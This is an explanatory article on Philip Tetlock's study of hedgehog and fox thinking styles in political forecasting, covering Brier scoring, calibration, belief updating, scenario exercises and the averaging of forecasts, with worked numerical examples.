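# Hedgehogs and Foxes: Thinking Style and Accuracy in Expert Political Forecasting

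## Where the distinction comes from and how forecasts are scored

In a study of political forecasts lasting about twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts who drew on many considerations were more accurate than experts who explained events through one big idea. He called the first group foxes and the second hedgehogs.

The journalist Dan Gardner and Tetlock wrote in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that the foxes beat random guessing, and sometimes a simple rule that predicts more of the same, but only by a modest margin. Formal statistical models beat both foxes and hedgehogs. Tetlock took the names from an essay in literary criticism, and the usual way of scoring such forecasts comes from meteorology.

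### The proverb and the essay

Isaiah Berlin's 1953 essay *The Hedgehog and the Fox* made famous a line by Archilochus, a Greek poet of the seventh century BC: "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing." The rest of the poem is lost. The line survives because Zenobius, a Greek sophist, copied it into a collection of proverbs, where he wrote that it also occurs in Homer. The essay's editor thinks Zenobius probably meant the *Margites*, a comic epic that scholars no longer credit to Homer.

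Nobody knows what Archilochus meant. Erasmus included the saying in his *Adages* of 1500 and, as Slate's *On the Origins of Foxes and Hedgehogs* (2014) recounts, firmly favored the hedgehog, because hunters often catch the fox despite its many wiles, while dogs can do nothing to a hedgehog rolled into a ball of spines.

Berlin, an Oxford philosopher, read the line as a metaphor for two kinds of mind. Hedgehogs relate everything to a single central vision, while foxes pursue many ends, often unrelated and sometimes contradictory, and feel no need to fit them into one scheme. He counted Dante, Plato, Hegel, Dostoevsky and Proust as hedgehogs, and Shakespeare, Aristotle, Montaigne, Erasmus, Pushkin and Joyce as foxes. The distinction introduced the essay's main subject, Tolstoy's view of history. Berlin hypothesized that Tolstoy was by nature a fox but believed in being a hedgehog, and therefore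 misunderstood his own achievement.

When Berlin introduced the dichotomy, he warned that it becomes artificial, and eventually absurd, if pressed. In September 1980 a reader named John Bowman complained in The New York Review of Books that Berlin's version had displaced an older one, in which the two animals are enemies and the hedgehog wins. Bowman quoted Guy Davenport's translation, where the fox knows "eleventythree" tricks and still gets caught. Berlin replied there two weeks later that he was no Greek scholar, but that three scholars he had consulted had told him the meaning was unclear and his reading possible. He said he had used the line only to introduce his thoughts about Tolstoy, that his publisher had suggested the title, and that he had never thought foxes superior to hedgehogs. He later told the philosopher Ramin Jahanbegloo that he had meant the classification as an enjoyable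 intellectual game, but people had taken it seriously.

### From a game to a measured trait

Tetlock turned Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs and foxes into a scale. He gave experts a questionnaire and used their answers to place them between the two poles, whereas Berlin had sorted writers, most of them long dead, by reading their books and making a critic's judgment. Tetlock could then compare each expert's position on the scale with their forecasting record.

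The blog Overcoming Bias reprinted the thirteen items in *Quiz*. The first describes Berlin's two types and has the experts place themselves between them. The others measure the contrast indirectly. For example, experts say whether politics is more like a cloud, inherently unpredictable, or like a clock, which anyone with enough knowledge could predict. They also say whether people more often go wrong by dropping good ideas too quickly than by sticking with bad ones too long, whether they still want to hear a different opinion after making up their minds, and whether they dislike questions that have many possible answers. Tetlock derived weights for the items from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding what a set of answers has in common. In the blog's rescaled version, totals run from −54 for a complete hedgehog to +54 for a complete fox, and the item about Berlin counts most,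 at 7 points either way.

Tetlock's trait is narrower than Berlin's contrast. Mellers, Stone and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), treat it as a thinking style, meaning how people typically think rather than what they think about or how well they can think. They describe hedgehogs as preferring simple explanations of politics and foxes as preferring an eclectic mix of causes. They add that Tetlock's concept draws on what psychologists call the need for closure, the desire to reach a conclusion quickly and end ambiguity. Berlin's contrast was about whether a person has a single vision of life as a whole, so someone can be a fox in Tetlock's sense and a hedgehog in Berlin's. The statistician Nate Silver, for example, chose a fox as the logo of his news site FiveThirtyEight, based on Tetlock's idea of foxes, but Slate considered him clearly a hedgehog in Berlin's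 sense because he had a systematic central vision.

A questionnaire also depends on people knowing how they think, and Berlin thought Tolstoy was mistaken about himself. Someone like Tolstoy, a fox who believed in being a hedgehog, might well have given a hedgehog's answers.

### Scoring a forecast

Unlike the claim that Proust was a hedgehog, a forecast can be checked, but only if the forecaster has committed to something specific. In the talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), Tetlock described political advisers on the left and the right who had been wrong about the Soviet Union in the 1980s and produced bizarre rationalisations afterwards. Vague wording makes such rationalisations easy, because an adviser who says that unrest "may well" spread can claim to have been right whatever happens.

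A probability forecast prevents that escape by putting a percentage on an event with clear terms and a deadline. Mellers and colleagues give the example of whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. A single forecast is still weak evidence of accuracy, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. A fair test needs many forecasts and a rule for adding up the errors.

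The usual rule comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Meteorologists had been arguing about how to verify forecasts for more than half a century, wrote Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, and one of the main difficulties was that they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The score that now carries his name works as follows. Count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, take the gap between the stated probability and that number, square the gap, and average the squares over all the questions:

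Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A forecaster who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores (0.75 − 1)², or 0.0625. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.5625. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 regardless of what happens.

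Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who says 60% for something that does not happen scores 0.36, while one who says 90% scores 0.81. Squaring also gives forecasters no reason to report a probability other than the one they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, which is 0.16. If she says 100% to sound decisive or 60% to play safe, her expected score is 0.20. In general, someone who believes *q* and says *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², and the second term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

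### Ten questions and three forecasters

The score combines two different abilities. In an invented example that helps distinguish them, three forecasters answer the same ten questions, and four of the ten events happen.

Forecaster A says 40% every time. Each of the four events that happen adds 0.36 and each of the six that do not adds 0.16, for a total of 2.40. Dividing by the ten events gives a score of 0.24.

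Forecaster B says 80% on five of the questions and 0% on the other five. Four of the first five events happen and none of the rest do. The four events that happen add 0.04 each, the 80% forecast that misses adds 0.64, and the 0% forecasts add nothing. The total is 0.80, which averages to a score of 0.08 over the ten questions.

Forecaster C picks the same five questions as B but says 100% on those and 0% on the others. Nine answers are perfect. The tenth is completely wrong and adds a full point, so C scores 0.10.

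A used only a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable cases. A real forecaster has to take the base rate from the past and decide which past cases are comparable, so they would need luck or hindsight to get exactly 40%. Tetlock compared his experts with one benchmark that was calculated with hindsight. It was a base rate for the whole period, including events that happened after the experts answered. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, another post on Overcoming Bias, says the benchmark "cheats".

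Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated because 40% of the events A gave a 40% chance happened. Forecaster B is too, because 80% of the events B gave an 80% chance happened and none of the events B gave a 0% chance did. Forecaster C is not perfectly calibrated, because only 80% of the events C called certain happened.

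Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A has none, having given every question the same probability. One can think of a forecaster as first sorting questions into more and less likely groups, then giving each group a probability. B and C sorted the questions in the same way, so they have equally good discrimination, and they differ only in the probability they gave one group.

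The Brier score splits exactly along these lines:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error and discrimination both rely on grouping the questions by the probability that the forecaster stated. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all the questions. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, here 40%, averaged the same way. Uncertainty is the overall share of events that happened multiplied by the share that did not happen, 0.4 × 0.6, and it depends only on the questions.

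| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 40% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B: 80% and 0% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| C: 100% and 0% | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

C scores 0.02 worse than B, entirely because of overconfidence. Underconfidence can worsen a score by as much or more. A fourth forecaster who sorted the questions the same way but gave forecasts of 60% and 20% would discriminate exactly as well as B and C, yet would score 0.12, worse than both.

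A forecaster can be well calibrated and know very little. Gardner and Tetlock, in Cato Unbound, rank weather forecasters among the best calibrated of the professions researchers have studied, level with professional bridge players. They attribute this to the habit of making explicit predictions and revising them after quick, clear feedback. But for weather more than about a week ahead, they write, one might as well flip a coin. Like A, a meteorologist who therefore forecasts the season's usual frequency of rain is well calibrated but can't tell wet days from dry ones.

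Because of the uncertainty term, Brier scores are safest to compare between people who answered the same questions. If only one event in ten had happened, a forecaster who said 10% every time would have scored 0.09 without knowing which events would happen. That is better than C's 0.10 and only slightly worse than B's 0.08, even though B and C did have some knowledge of this.

Published scores also come on two scales, one from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 2. Mellers and colleagues use the second, which adds the squared gap for the event happening to the squared gap for it not happening. For a yes-or-no question, this doubles the score. Their example of a 75% forecast that comes true scores 0.125 instead of 0.0625, and B's 0.08 would become 0.16. The US National Weather Service used another variant, a slightly modified form of Brier's score, according to *A new measure of forecast skill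 using the Brier score* (1988).

B's lead over C depends on a single question. If the fifth event in their likelier group had also happened, C would have scored a perfect 0 and B 0.02, so the overconfident forecaster would have looked better. A bold forecaster can easily be lucky over ten questions, but luck matters less in Tetlock's study, where the experts made some 28,000 predictions in total.

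## Tetlock's twenty-year study and what it found

Tetlock recalled in an interview with the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton that he began collecting forecasts in the mid-1980s, before Mikhail Gorbachev took over the Soviet Communist Party. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) analyzes forecasts up to 2003. He had already reported some of the findings in journal papers in 1998 and 1999. The subtitle of the 1998 paper, "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right", imitates an expert whose forecast has failed. The 2017 edition of the book adds a preface on later research.

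In the book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock set two tests for good political judgment. Good judges should "get it right", meaning that their beliefs match what happens in the world, and "think the right way", meaning that their beliefs are consistent with each other and change when the evidence changes. Some colleagues doubted that anyone could score political judgment, because each camp in a political argument tends to have its own standards for being right. Tetlock responded by asking large numbers of experts large numbers of questions and scoring everyone by the same rules. Any single question might be unfair to someone, but he expected the unfairness to cancel out over thousands of questions.

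### The experts and the questions

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose professions included "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends" (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). They came from universities, government and think tanks. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field, according to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*. They were not a random sample of the people who comment on politics, because all of them had agreed to let a psychologist score their forecasts and some pundits would have refused.

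Each question had three possible outcomes. Collins's examples include whether a government will lose, retain or strengthen its position at the next election, and whether economic growth will be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10.

Suppose an expert rates "worse" 1, "same" 6 and "better" 3, which amount to probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%. If things stay the same, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.09, which average about 0.09. If things get better, they are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.49, which average about 0.29. Someone who gives each outcome one chance in three scores 0.22 whatever happens. The expert therefore does better than this guesser if things stay the same, but worse if they improve.

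This format probably explains why accounts of the study disagree about its size. Tschoegl and Armstrong give a total of 82,361 forecasts, while others, such as Sookocheff in *why foxes make better decisions than hedgehogs*, give 28,000 from the same 284 experts. Dividing 82,361 by three gives about 27,450, so the larger figure seems to be the number of probabilities and the smaller one the number of questions answered. Since 82,361 is not an exact multiple of three, a few answers must have had more or fewer parts.

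On that reading, the average expert answered just under a hundred questions, which is enough to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one with some confidence. But a comparison of thinking styles depends most on the number of experts, which was 284. More forecasts from the same people would improve the estimate of each person's accuracy without adding any foxes or hedgehogs to the sample.

Experts answered questions both inside and outside their specialties. Tetlock called these well-informed professionals dilettantes when they forecast outside their field. Because a specialist on one region was a dilettante on another, he could separate the benefit of knowing a subject from general forecasting skill. He also had Berkeley undergraduates, who knew much less, answer questions for comparison. Some questions were about the near future and others about events five years away.

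### The hedgehog–fox scale

Some of the thirteen questionnaire items are about politics, and others are about the expert's own habits. In the version that *Quiz* reprints, experts move five points toward the hedgehog end if they agree that "we are closer than many think to achieving parsimonious explanations of politics," and five points toward the fox end if they say they can usually see how both sides could be right in most conflicts.

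Tetlock reported a reliability of 0.81 for the scale. The figure is a Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that rises toward 1 as people who lean one way on some items lean the same way on the rest. For *k* equally weighted items whose average correlation with each other is *r*, it works out as follows:

alpha = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With thirteen items, an average correlation of 0.25 between items gives an alpha of 0.81. The total score can therefore be fairly dependable even when answers to any two questions are only loosely related, because the quirks of single items average out. That alpha is good for a short questionnaire, though it measures only consistency.

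The factor analysis also produced a second factor, which Tetlock called decisiveness. He did not report its reliability. Two of the items seem to fit that label well: making important decisions quickly and confidently, and getting annoyed when listening to people who cannot make up their minds. A person might agree with both and still have an eclectic view of what drives politics. Tetlock organized his main comparisons around the hedgehog–fox factor, and later researchers have tested whether the items form a single scale.

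### How the experts compared with simple rules

Tetlock compared the experts with several mechanical forecasting methods. The crudest gave each of the three outcomes the same probability. He called it the chimp, after the image of a chimpanzee throwing darts.

Tetlock also tried two base rates drawn from the recent past, a "restrictive" one that used a narrower set of comparable cases and an "expansive" one that used a wider set. He added the base rate for the whole period, which used hindsight.

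Extrapolation is more specific because it predicts that the recent trend in whatever the question asks about will continue. It also had two versions, cautious and aggressive, which differed in how much probability they gave to the trend continuing.

The most elaborate benchmarks were autoregressive distributed lag models. A model of this kind predicts a quantity from its own past values and from the past values of other quantities. A simple one for economic growth might look like this:

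growth this year = *a* + *b* × (growth last year) + *c* × (oil price last year)

A statistician chooses *a*, *b* and *c* to fit past data as closely as possible and then applies the equation to the year ahead. The equation contains no theory of the economy beyond the choice of what to include.

The scores below come from *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*. They use a more complicated measure than the Brier score. Higher scores are better, and the average expert scored zero.

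| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.070 |
| Cautious extrapolation | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.000 |
| Base rate for the whole period | 0.000 |
| Chance | −0.010 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Recent base rate, restrictive | −0.025 |
| Recent base rate, expansive | −0.045 |

Foxes forecast more accurately than chance and hedgehogs less accurately, with a gap of 0.040 between the two groups. The statistical models outperformed the foxes by a larger margin, 0.055, so replacing a fox with a model would have improved political forecasts in those years more than replacing a hedgehog with a fox.

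Tetlock also measured how much of the variation in outcomes each set of forecasts explained. The best human forecasters struggled to exceed 20%, and the worst hedgehogs explained less than 7%, while the lag models averaged 47%. Human forecasters came closer to matching simple extrapolation. It beat the average fox, but some foxes who were well above the fox average sometimes did better.

Both recent base rates did worse than chance. A forecaster who relies on the frequencies of the last few years assumes that the next few will be similar, but the Soviet Union collapsed during this period. The benchmark built with hindsight did much better, so a base rate's accuracy depended heavily on which past cases went into it.

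Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, relays a fair objection from the economist Bryan Caplan, that hard questions and fixed answer options make random guessing look better against the experts. A random guesser on Tetlock's questions picks from three sensible possibilities that somebody else has written. If the question were simply "what will happen to this government?", a random guesser would get nowhere, but a political scientist would at least name something plausible. Easy questions, such as whether France will still have a president next year, would also have helped the experts relative to chance. The comparison with chance is therefore weaker evidence about how much experts know than the popular version of the finding implies. The objection affects the comparison between foxes and hedgehogs much less, because they all faced the same format.

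Experts clearly outperformed the undergraduates but did only about as well as the dilettantes. Knowledge of politics evidently helped only up to the level of a well-read professional in a neighboring field. Armstrong had come to a similar view in 1980 after reviewing about a dozen small studies. He proposed the "seersucker theory," which holds that suckers will pay for seers however much evidence there is that seers do not exist.

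### Overconfidence and too much change

Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the book's major finding was overconfidence. When experts were 90% sure that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

Overconfidence worsens an expert's expected Brier score. An expert who says 90% when the true frequency is 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3 + (0.9 − 0.7)², or 0.25, whereas saying 70% would give a better score of 0.21. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question also gives 0.25, so overconfidence of this size cancels the benefit of knowing which outcome is more likely.

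Experts also gave change too high a probability and the status quo too low a one, more so in their own field than outside it, according to Steve LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*. They especially overestimated the likelihood of rare events. A specialist can think of more ways for a regime to fall than an outsider can, and perhaps each one makes a fall seem a little more likely.

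Hedgehogs had this fault more than foxes did, and LeCompte presents it as the source of their worse scores. Some hedgehogs expected change for the better and others change for the worse, and Tschoegl and Armstrong note that the hedgehogs' average forecast differed little from the foxes'. Individual hedgehogs, however, were too sure of their differing forecasts.

### What separated good forecasters from bad ones

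Average accuracy was close to chance, but some forecasters were consistently better than others. Those who did better on short-term questions also did better on long-term ones, and those who did well in their specialty also did well outside it. If everyone had been guessing, success on one set of questions should not have carried over to another. Tetlock therefore looked for what made some people better forecasters.

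Tetlock first looked at the experts' backgrounds and found that education, years of experience, working inside or outside a university, and access to classified information made no statistically significant difference to their accuracy. Their beliefs mattered only slightly more. There was no significant difference between left and right, or between realists, who explain world politics by power and interest, and idealists, who give more weight to law and cooperation. Whether experts were "boomsters", who are optimistic about human potential, or "doomsters" had a weak effect. Moderates generally did somewhat better than extremists on each of these scales.

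Thinking style had the strongest relationship with accuracy. It was significant at the 1% level, meaning that a relationship this strong would appear less than one time in a hundred if the two were unrelated. Foxes did better on both parts of the accuracy score, calibration and discrimination. They were therefore doing more than making cautious forecasts, which can improve calibration but not discrimination.

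Later reviewers put the correlation between fox scores and calibration at 0.30 or 0.35. Squaring the correlation shows that thinking style accounted for roughly 9% to 12% of the differences in calibration between experts, with the rest due to other factors, including chance. That is a respectable result for personality research, and thinking style predicted calibration better than anything else Tetlock tried. Cato Unbound describes the two groups as overlapping yet statistically distinguishable, and with a correlation of this size, a good number of hedgehogs would have forecast better than the typical fox.

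Extreme views hardly affected the foxes' accuracy and may even have improved it slightly. Hedgehogs with extreme views, however, did far worse than moderate hedgehogs and were the worst forecasters.

Fame was the only feature of an expert's career that had some connection with accuracy. Better-known experts forecast a little worse, and those who appeared more in the media were more overconfident. Tetlock attributed this to what producers want. He asked Knowledge at Wharton's listeners to imagine a television program choosing between two experts on Saudi Arabia. One confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup within a couple of years. The other describes some sources of instability and some strong forces against change, and concludes that the status quo will probably continue. He thought the program would obviously invite the first.

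That account may well be right, but years of being asked for firm opinions on television could also make a cautious person less cautious, which would produce the same correlation. Tetlock's figures don't distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be true.

### Hedgehogs in their own field

Foxes forecast better inside their specialty than outside it, as one would expect, but hedgehogs forecast worse in the field they knew best. These opposite results offset each other in the average, so experts as a whole did about as well inside their specialty as outside it. The average is therefore not evidence that special knowledge is useless for forecasting.

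Hedgehogs' long-range forecasts in their own field were especially weak. LeCompte gives two reasons: their rigid view of the world became less accurate the further ahead they projected it, and their thinking became less flexible the more they knew. Experts with a single theory and a lot of knowledge have many facts to defend that theory, but outside their field they have fewer and may be more willing to admit that a question is hard.

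This is the book's most surprising result about expertise, but it deserves more caution than the main finding, the foxes' general advantage. Comparing hedgehogs' long-range forecasts within their specialty means dividing 284 people and their answers into several smaller groups, in which a few stubborn individuals can have a large effect. The foxes' general advantage is more reliable because it held for short and long horizons, and for both specialists and dilettantes.

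Nobody forecast well over the long range. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock said that on questions about five years ahead, it was very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than the dart-throwing chimpanzee, and that those who managed it did no better than simple extrapolation. Even where foxes beat hedgehogs at that range, they still forecast poorly.

### Changing one's mind after a surprise

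Accuracy was the first of Tetlock's two tests. For the second, whether people change their beliefs as they should, he needed a standard for how far a surprised expert ought to move, and he took it from Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

new confidence in a theory = old confidence × (probability of the result if the theory is right ÷ overall probability of the result)

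In an invented example, an expert is 75% confident that her theory of a country's politics is right and gives a rival theory the other 25%. The chance of a coup is 90% if her theory is right and 30% if the rival is. Before anything happens, the overall chance of a coup is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 75%.

If the coup takes place, her confidence should rise 15 points, to 0.75 × (0.9 ÷ 0.75), or 90%. If it does not, her confidence should fall 45 points, to 0.75 × (0.1 ÷ 0.25), or 30%, because that result had only a 10% chance under her theory, against 25% overall. The drop is larger than the rise because her theory strongly predicted a coup.

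When their forecasts turned out wrong, Tetlock's foxes moved 59% of the distance that the theorem prescribed, and his hedgehogs moved 19%. When the forecasts turned out right, foxes moved 60% of the distance and hedgehogs 80%. In the example, the results would be:

| | After a coup | After no coup |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | 90% | 30% |
| Fox | 84% | 48% |
| Hedgehog | 87% | 66% |

Foxes were slow to change their beliefs, and about equally slow whether their forecasts had proved right or wrong. Hedgehogs changed theirs more than foxes did after correct forecasts, but hardly at all after wrong ones. Accounts of the study usually quote only the figures for wrong forecasts, 59% for foxes and 19% for hedgehogs, which makes foxes look somewhat better at learning from evidence, and hedgehogs somewhat worse, than the full results show.

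If this imbalance continued through a career, hedgehogs would grow steadily surer of their theories whether or not the theories were any good. Someone who revises perfectly should expect, before the event, no change in confidence on average. In the example, she has a 75% chance of gaining 15 points and a 25% chance of losing 45, which cancel exactly. The fox's partial revisions nearly cancel too. The hedgehog has a 75% chance of gaining 12 points and a 25% chance of losing about 8.5, for an average gain of almost 7 points per forecast. In some cases, hedgehogs even became more confident in their original position after a forecast had failed.

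The experts explained their failed forecasts in ways that left their theories intact, and hedgehogs did this more. The case for hedgehogs depends partly on whether these explanations were ever justified.

Experts also had less reason to revise their views because they remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they were. When Tetlock asked them to recall their forecasts, they overstated the probabilities they had given to what happened. They also remembered their rivals' forecasts as worse than they had been. Hedgehogs showed more of this hindsight bias than foxes did.

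Tetlock also found that experts were stricter with evidence that contradicted their views than with evidence that supported them. They asked harder questions about whether contrary evidence was authentic or typical and what motives lay behind it. Foxes did this too, and admitted it reluctantly. Hedgehogs did it more and defended it, arguing that challenges to established knowledge should meet a higher standard. That defense is partly reasonable, since a single odd result should not overturn a well-supported theory. But hedgehogs also responded less than foxes to the quality of contrary evidence, and someone applying a higher standard should still be able to tell strong evidence from weak.

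### When open-mindedness made forecasts worse

Tetlock tried scenario exercises on his experts, and they did not improve anyone's accuracy. In these exercises, participants work through several detailed stories about how the future might unfold before they settle on a forecast. Businesses and governments use them to make people consider other possibilities, which would be an obvious remedy if hedgehogs do badly because they neglect those possibilities.

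Foxes took the scenarios seriously and their scores got worse, while hedgehogs, who tended to dismiss scenarios that did not fit their theories, scored the same as before.

This seems to have happened because imagining an event in detail makes it feel more likely. The effect grew with the amount of detail, and it was stronger for foxes than for hedgehogs, for specialists than for dilettantes, and for stories about change than for stories in which things stay as they are. Experts who considered several stories raised their estimate for each, so their probabilities for a set of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%, the maximum possible. Tschoegl and Armstrong report that Tetlock led more foxes than hedgehogs into this error.

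Another invented case shows how the error turns into a bad forecast. A fox starts with 70% for no change, 15% for better and 15% for worse. She then spends an afternoon on vivid accounts of reform, revolution and collapse. Asked again about each outcome separately, she says 60%, 35% and 40%, which add up to 135%. She scales them down to total 100%, leaving 44% for no change, 26% for better and 30% for worse. If nothing changes, her average squared error has gone from 0.045 to about 0.15. If things get worse, the exercise will have improved her forecast. But experts were already expecting too much change, so an exercise that makes them expect still more will usually make their forecasts less accurate.

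When Tetlock showed experts that their probabilities did not add up, hedgehogs tended to return to the numbers they had given before the exercise, while foxes moved toward the proportions that the scenarios had suggested. The hedgehogs' stubbornness protected them from the scenarios' influence.

LeCompte describes the evidence that scenario exercises reduce accuracy as limited, and it is weaker than the evidence for the foxes' general advantage. The impossible totals are harder to dispute because anyone can check them by adding the numbers, without waiting for events to unfold.

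Scenarios about the past were more useful, at least for memory. When experts reviewed the conditions that had existed when they made a forecast, both foxes and hedgehogs recalled their original probabilities more accurately, though some of the bias remained. But when they imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100%, and the foxes' totals were the highest.

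## The case for foxes: why many considerations should beat one

Tetlock's scores show that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, but not why. He and Gardner have offered two reasons. Foxes combine many partial views, so some of the errors in those views cancel out. Foxes also doubt their own conclusions, which makes them less likely to forecast overconfidently.

Their 2011 essay for Cato Unbound describes how the two kinds of expert explained their forecasts. Hedgehogs applied one analytical tool to many different subjects, ignored whatever looked like a distraction, and were much more likely than foxes to call something "certain" or "impossible". They said "moreover" more often than "however", adding reasons for the conclusion they preferred. Foxes used many tools and sources, were often happy to say "maybe", and kept raising opposing points with "although", "but" and "however".

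Gardner and Tetlock also argue that people who are certain about politics are often wrong, because economies and governments are complex systems in which a small change can upset the balance among many opposing forces. The Arab uprisings of 2011 began with the suicidal protest of one Tunisian fruit seller. An Egyptian deciding whether to join the crowds in Cairo had to guess how many others would go and whether the soldiers would shoot, while everyone else was guessing too. Intelligence analysts knew that Tunisia and Egypt were ripe for unrest, but both countries had been that way for years, even decades.

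A forecaster with a single theory of revolutions will miss most of this. A forecaster with ten theories won't necessarily do better, because nine of them may be wrong. The case for foxes therefore depends on some reason to expect a mixture of imperfect views to be more accurate than the views it combines.

### A crowd inside one head

The argument for using many considerations draws on research on crowds. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton published an analysis of guesses people had made at a livestock fair about what an ox would weigh after slaughter. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, which was exactly right, according to a later check of Galton's notes. Tetlock and Gardner argue in *Superforecasting* (2015) that foxes do something similar on their own, by gathering many ideas from many sources and combining them into one conclusion. Good Judgment's *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox*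 quotes their summary, "In a word, they aggregate." Good Judgment advises forecasters to begin with the base rate, adjust it for the particulars of the case, and keep adding perspectives.

Suppose a fox wants to predict the turnout in a referendum. The opposition has called for a boycott, which suggests 20%. A poll suggests 55%, and past referendums suggest 80%. The fox averages the three figures and predicts about 52%. The actual turnout is 60%.

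| Basis | Estimate | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boycott | 20 | 1,600 | 1,003 |
| Poll | 55 | 25 | 11 |
| Past referendums | 80 | 400 | 803 |
| Average | 51.7 | 675 | 606 |

The fox's answer of 51.7 is 8.3 points too low, for a squared error of 69. That is far below 675, the average squared error of the three estimates, and the difference is exactly their variance, which is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average:

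squared error of the average = average squared error − variance

In the example, 69 = 675 − 606, after rounding. The rule holds for any set of numbers. Each estimate's error is the error of the average plus that estimate's distance from the average. Squaring these sums and averaging them leaves only the squared error of the average and the variance, because the distances above the average cancel the distances below it and the cross terms disappear.

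Variance can't be negative, so the average's squared error is never larger than the mean squared error of the individual estimates, though it can be larger than that of the best one. The poll was only 5 points off, with a squared error of 25, so a forecaster who trusted the poll alone would have beaten the fox. Much of the disagreement between foxes and hedgehogs is therefore about whether anyone can tell beforehand which consideration to trust. Hedgehogs think they can do this, and a fox takes the average on the bet that they are usually wrong.

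The same rule applies to probabilities, because the Brier score is also a squared error. Suppose three lines of thought lead to probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30% for an event. Their average is 60% and their variance is 0.06. Whether or not the event happens, the Brier score of the average forecast will be 0.06 lower, and so better, than the average of the three separate scores.

Averaging views helps less when they err in the same direction. In an example from *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom*, someone guesses 25 and then 35 when the true number is 40. The average, 30, beats the first guess but not the second, because both guesses were too low. A second guess of 55 would have been less accurate than 35, but it would have brought the average to exactly 40. A less accurate consideration can therefore be worth including if it errs in a different direction from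 the others.

### What happened when Tetlock averaged the experts

If foxes already do some averaging in their heads, then averaging several foxes together should add less than averaging several hedgehogs. Tetlock's data fit this prediction. Collins reports that the average of the foxes' forecasts was more accurate than about 70% of the foxes, while the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of the hedgehogs. For comparison, Gardner and Tetlock write in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound) that averages often beat at least 80% of the people who contributed to them.

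Individual foxes were more accurate than individual hedgehogs, but the two groups' average forecasts were about equally accurate. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021) shows how this can happen with two invented crowds of three. The members of one crowd miss the truth by 12, −14 and 3, and the members of the other by 0, −2 and 1. The average squared error is about 116 in the first crowd and less than 2 in the second. Yet both crowds' averages miss by a third of a unit, because the first crowd's large errors nearly cancel.

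Tetlock's hedgehogs resembled the first crowd. They were badly wrong in different directions, so their average forecast did well. But the figures don't prove that foxes were averaging, because the forecasts of people who are merely cautious are also closer together and would also gain little from being averaged.

### Adding up weak cues

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes studied a cruder way of combining considerations. He put the cues that experts use for a prediction on a common scale and added them up with equal weights. Someone using this method still has to choose the cues and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but doesn't have to decide which matters most.

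In one case, Dawes wanted to predict how highly the faculty at the University of Oregon would rate psychology students after a few years of graduate study. An equally weighted sum of the students' entrance exam scores, undergraduate grades and college selectivity had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings. The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19, although Dawes could compare those for only 23 of the 111 students.

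He presented this comparison alongside four others. The figures below are correlations with the right answer, so higher is better. The last column is for regression, which Dawes tested on new cases using the weights that best fit past ones.

| What they predicted | Average judge | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
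| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

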